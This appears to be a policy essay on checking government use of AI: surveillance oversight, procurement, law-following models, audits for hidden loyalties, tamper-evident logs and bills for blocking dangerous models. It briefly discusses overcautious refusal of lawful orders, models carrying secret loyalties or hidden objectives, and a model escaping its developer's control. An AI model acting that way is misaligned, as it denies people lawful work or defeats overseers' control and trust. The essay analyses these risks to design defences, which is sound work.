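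An outside advocate might have helped in May 2006, when the court first approved the bulk collection of phone records. No judge wrote a full opinion explaining that decision until August 2013. The advocate could have argued, as the ACLU later did in New York, that "relevant" records can't mean everybody's records. The judge might still have approved the program, but would have had to answer the argument.

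The court can decline to appoint an advocate, and the government can avoid the court altogether, as Bush did in 2001. It may be able to do so legally, because an agency usually needs no court order to run a model on records it already holds. In that case, no advocate would hear about it.

### Limits written into law

Congress could regulate what agencies do with data as well as how they get it. For example, it could require a court order before a model builds a profile of an American who isn't under investigation. Forethought also proposes barring agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. It suggests adding such rules to the annual defense and intelligence bills, because Congress passes few other bills.

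FISA didn't stop Bush's surveillance in 2001, but it gave Justice Department lawyers grounds to object in 2004. A law on AI surveillance would probably work similarly, so it would need people inside the government who knew about the program and insisted on obeying the law. It would also need to require officials to publish their interpretation of it. Otherwise, government lawyers could secretly stretch its wording, as they did with "relevant".

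For weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to approve some uses, and using software that blocks weapons from operating in certain places. Forethought's 2025 coup report justifies the first measure by noting that forces of just a few battalions have carried out successful coups. A limit low enough to prevent that might be too low for a general who needs thousands of drones in a war. Blocking the weapons from operating in American cities unless a second official approves would interfere much less with a war abroad. Whoever controls the software updates could remove the block, so the same commander should not control them.

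### Buying from several suppliers

The coup report recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, partly as protection against hidden loyalties. Having several suppliers also protects the government from a company that threatens to withdraw its product. NASA tried this in 2014, when it hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion, but its capsule had serious faults on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned without its crew. When Elon Musk threatened to retire SpaceX's capsule in June 2025, NASA had no working alternative from Boeing.

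The Pentagon has several suppliers of frontier models, but it must pay to approve and maintain each of them on classified networks, so it could drop all but one to save money. Having several suppliers also makes it easier for officials to get around a company's refusal, as the telegraph company ITT found in 1945 and Anthropic in 2026.

Companies can't easily agree to refuse the same uses, because that might violate antitrust law. Forethought suggests that AI researchers at different companies make individual pledges instead, and enforce their red lines with boycotts. Researchers have bargaining power because they are expensive and hard to replace. That power will shrink if AI takes over more of their work, so they would do better to organize soon.

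### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-following AI* obeys the law even when its user orders otherwise. Its supporters still have to decide which laws it should follow, how sure it must be that an action is illegal, and when it should apply the rule. Forethought proposes that, at a minimum, government models shouldn't help anyone undermine the constitutional order.

That minimum would have applied in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The country's constitution lets parliament end martial law by a majority vote, so an order to stop members from voting was plainly illegal, and a well-trained model could have recognized this.

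Bush's surveillance program would have been much harder for a law-following AI to judge, because John Yoo soon wrote a legal opinion supporting it. A model trained to accept the executive's legal opinions would have run the program. One trained to reach its own conclusions might have refused, but then its developer would have helped decide how much power a president has during a war. Law-following AI is therefore probably a better defense against a coup than against officials who have a legal opinion supporting them.

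It could also reduce speed and reliability. Forethought warns against models that refuse too much, and a model that was slow to carry out a lawful order during an attack could get people killed.

### Who should decide what a model refuses?

Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" applies even more strongly to refusals built into a model than to a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's networks, but a refusal trained into the model works there automatically, even if nobody at the company knows what the user asked for. Forethought considers this an advantage. The coup report admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but lists technically enforced terms of service among those that a leader can't remove alone. Voters can't remove those terms by electing somebody else either, so a safeguard that constrains a would-be dictator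 also gives the developer unelected power.

Congress could reduce that power by writing a short list of things every government model must refuse to do. Soldiers' duty to disobey plainly illegal orders likewise comes from the law rather than from weapons makers. An executive order already requires AI in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought wants Congress to refine those requirements and put them into law. A public list would apply equally to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't treat one company's compliance as hostility.

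A model should also refuse openly, so that officials know it has refused and can give the task to a person. The developer then withholds its help without stopping the government from acting. This becomes less true as agencies let go of the people who could do the work, and if none are left, a refusal amounts to a veto over the government's action.

Until Congress acts, the objection is largely right. Developers decide what to refuse, and they could do so for commercial or political reasons. The Pentagon can buy another model or exclude the developer, as it did with Anthropic. The public has little say in either decision.

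### Checking for hidden loyalties

Governments have unknowingly bought products that secretly served other governments. More than 120 countries bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned since 1970. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. An expert with access to the design could find the flaw, but most customers relied on the seller.

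The Forethought coup report recommends that auditors examine a model, its training data and the code that trained it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, not inspect its internal workings or training data. These results are encouraging, but an executive hiding a loyalty would try much harder to defeat the auditors and might control the records they needed. Forethought therefore also recommends security that protects models from the company's senior executives.

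Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they can replace one who asks awkward questions. An auditor chosen by the Pentagon might not look very hard for signs that a model is loyal to the president. Several auditors with different clients would be safer, but each would need access to valuable secrets, which would give spies more people to target.

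### Logs that overseers can read

AI systems can record everything they are asked and everything they do, which makes them easier to audit than people. But Forethought points out that the government's contracts often forbid the developer to retain any data, so the agency that used the model may have the only copy. Forethought wants the law to require complete logs and treat them as federal records. Software would search them for suspicious behavior and alert an outside body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Agency staff who noticed something wrong would also get clearer protection for telling Congress.

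The CIA's destruction of its interrogation tapes shows why an agency shouldn't hold the only copy of its records. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, a senior CIA official, ordered 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed. The Senate Intelligence Committee began its investigation after the press revealed this two years later. Prosecutors charged nobody over the destruction.

An agency could guard against this without handing over its secrets. Each day it would run the logs through a standard mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and send only the fingerprint to Congress or a court. Nobody can work out the logs from the fingerprint, but changing even one word in the logs would change the fingerprint. An investigator who later got the logs could use the fingerprint to detect any tampering, and an agency that had lost the logs would have to explain why. Rodriguez could still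 have destroyed the tapes under this system, but Congress would have known they existed.

Outsiders may also get some of these records through the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal records, though agencies can withhold classified ones. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the act to get the White House's unpublished testing framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*.

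### AI for Congress and the courts

More logs will not help overseers who don't have time to read them. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have their own AI tools and staff who understand the technology. It also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the 1970s until 1995.

The office did well in 1984, when President Reagan wanted to build a space-based defense against nuclear missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified information, concluded in a report for the office that the chance of a near-perfect defense was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the report, but the office refused. The president couldn't close the office because it didn't work for the White House. Congress itself closed it in 1995, to save about $20 million a year.

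Congress could pass a law giving its cleared staff the same early access to frontier models that the June order gives parts of the executive branch. This would slightly increase the risk of leaks, but members in Jay Rockefeller's position would no longer have to assess a secret program without technical help. The access would help only if lawmakers wanted it, and members who are content not to know about a program might not use it.

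### Dates for expiry and disclosure

When a law has an expiry date, its supporters must persuade legislators again to keep it. The section of law behind the bulk phone-records program expired on June 1, 2015. Senate leaders had wanted to renew it unchanged, but they accepted reform the next day. The 2026 lapse of Section 702 had less effect because the surveillance court had already approved another year of collection. An expiry date for an AI program should therefore also end any approvals granted under that program, with a short period for winding down. The security risk is that a useful program will stop because Congress fails to agree.

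Congress has set deadlines for declassification before. In 1992 it ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the president certified that a particular release would do harm. Trump and Biden both postponed some releases, and officials released most of the remaining records only in 2025. A president could use the same exception to delay the release of AI records. A stricter exception would suit AI better, and so would a shorter deadline, since a model's test results lose much of their military value once better models are available. Two years might be enough for a test score, though not for a description of how a model designs a pathogen.

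### Blocking a dangerous model

The government also needs a way to stop a dangerous model. It can already do this crudely with an export-control letter, like the one that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Congress has considered several alternatives that would make this power more predictable.

Until November, the main proposed safeguard was the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (described in Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026, and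 Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department |
| How much harm must the model threaten? | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
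| Who checks the developers? | Evaluators with a government license | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| What happens to state laws? | States can't add rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar, and states also can't suspend a model over such risks |

*The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would have improved on the way the government handled Fable 5. It lets the secretary issue a provisional order quickly, but the secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic had complained that Lutnick's letter was vague about the danger. An order under the act has to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and several congressional committees get a copy within three days.

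But a provisional order can last up to 45 days and the secretary doesn't have to publish it, so the whole Fable 5 dispute could have taken place under one unpublished order. The secretary also appoints the official who advises on these orders, and can ignore that official's advice. A secretary who wanted to punish a company might find the act almost as convenient as an export-control letter. The act would stop federal officials from using other powers to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick had cited the danger of foreign military use, so he might have argued that export controls still applied.

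Anthropic's draft would give a judge much more control by having the court decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department. Under that rule, the department would have had to defend its claims about Fable 5 against Anthropic's own tests. For people worried about fusion, this is the best idea in the draft. Safety advocates mostly opposed the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also give the Commerce Department no way to set standards later, even though the draft would override many state safety laws. In June, Anthropic had asked for the government to have legal authority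 to block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic may have been thinking of its own experience with the Trump administration. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft included only some of the ideas the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also said that the company would rewrite the wording on state laws.

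Both sides have a point. The government can't wait for a trial when a model has escaped its developer's control, but 45 days is too long to leave that power with a secretary who has a grudge. Congress could let the secretary act at once but make the order expire after two weeks unless a judge, without deferring to the government, confirmed it. Federal courts already use a 14-day limit for emergency orders that they issue without hearing the other side. Under this rule, the government would have had to justify the Fable 5 order in court to keep it in force for 18 days.

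Newer bills give the executive more power. By December 4 there were three serious ones, according to Hashim and colleagues, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

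If AI is as dangerous as some of the companies' own employees fear, Congress may well need to go this far. But every release that needs a license gives officials another chance to demand a favor, and evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to see its success as their own. A tougher safety law therefore needs stronger protection against political misuse, including written standards and quick access to a judge.

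None of these bills seemed likely to pass quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Democratic majorities may be more willing to act, but some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

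Even a perfect rule for blocking models would leave much of the government's own use of AI unchecked. The July FRONTIER Act has the same exception for lawful federal activity as California's SB 53, so neither the licensed evaluators nor the commerce secretary would have to act on a reckless but legal use by the Pentagon.
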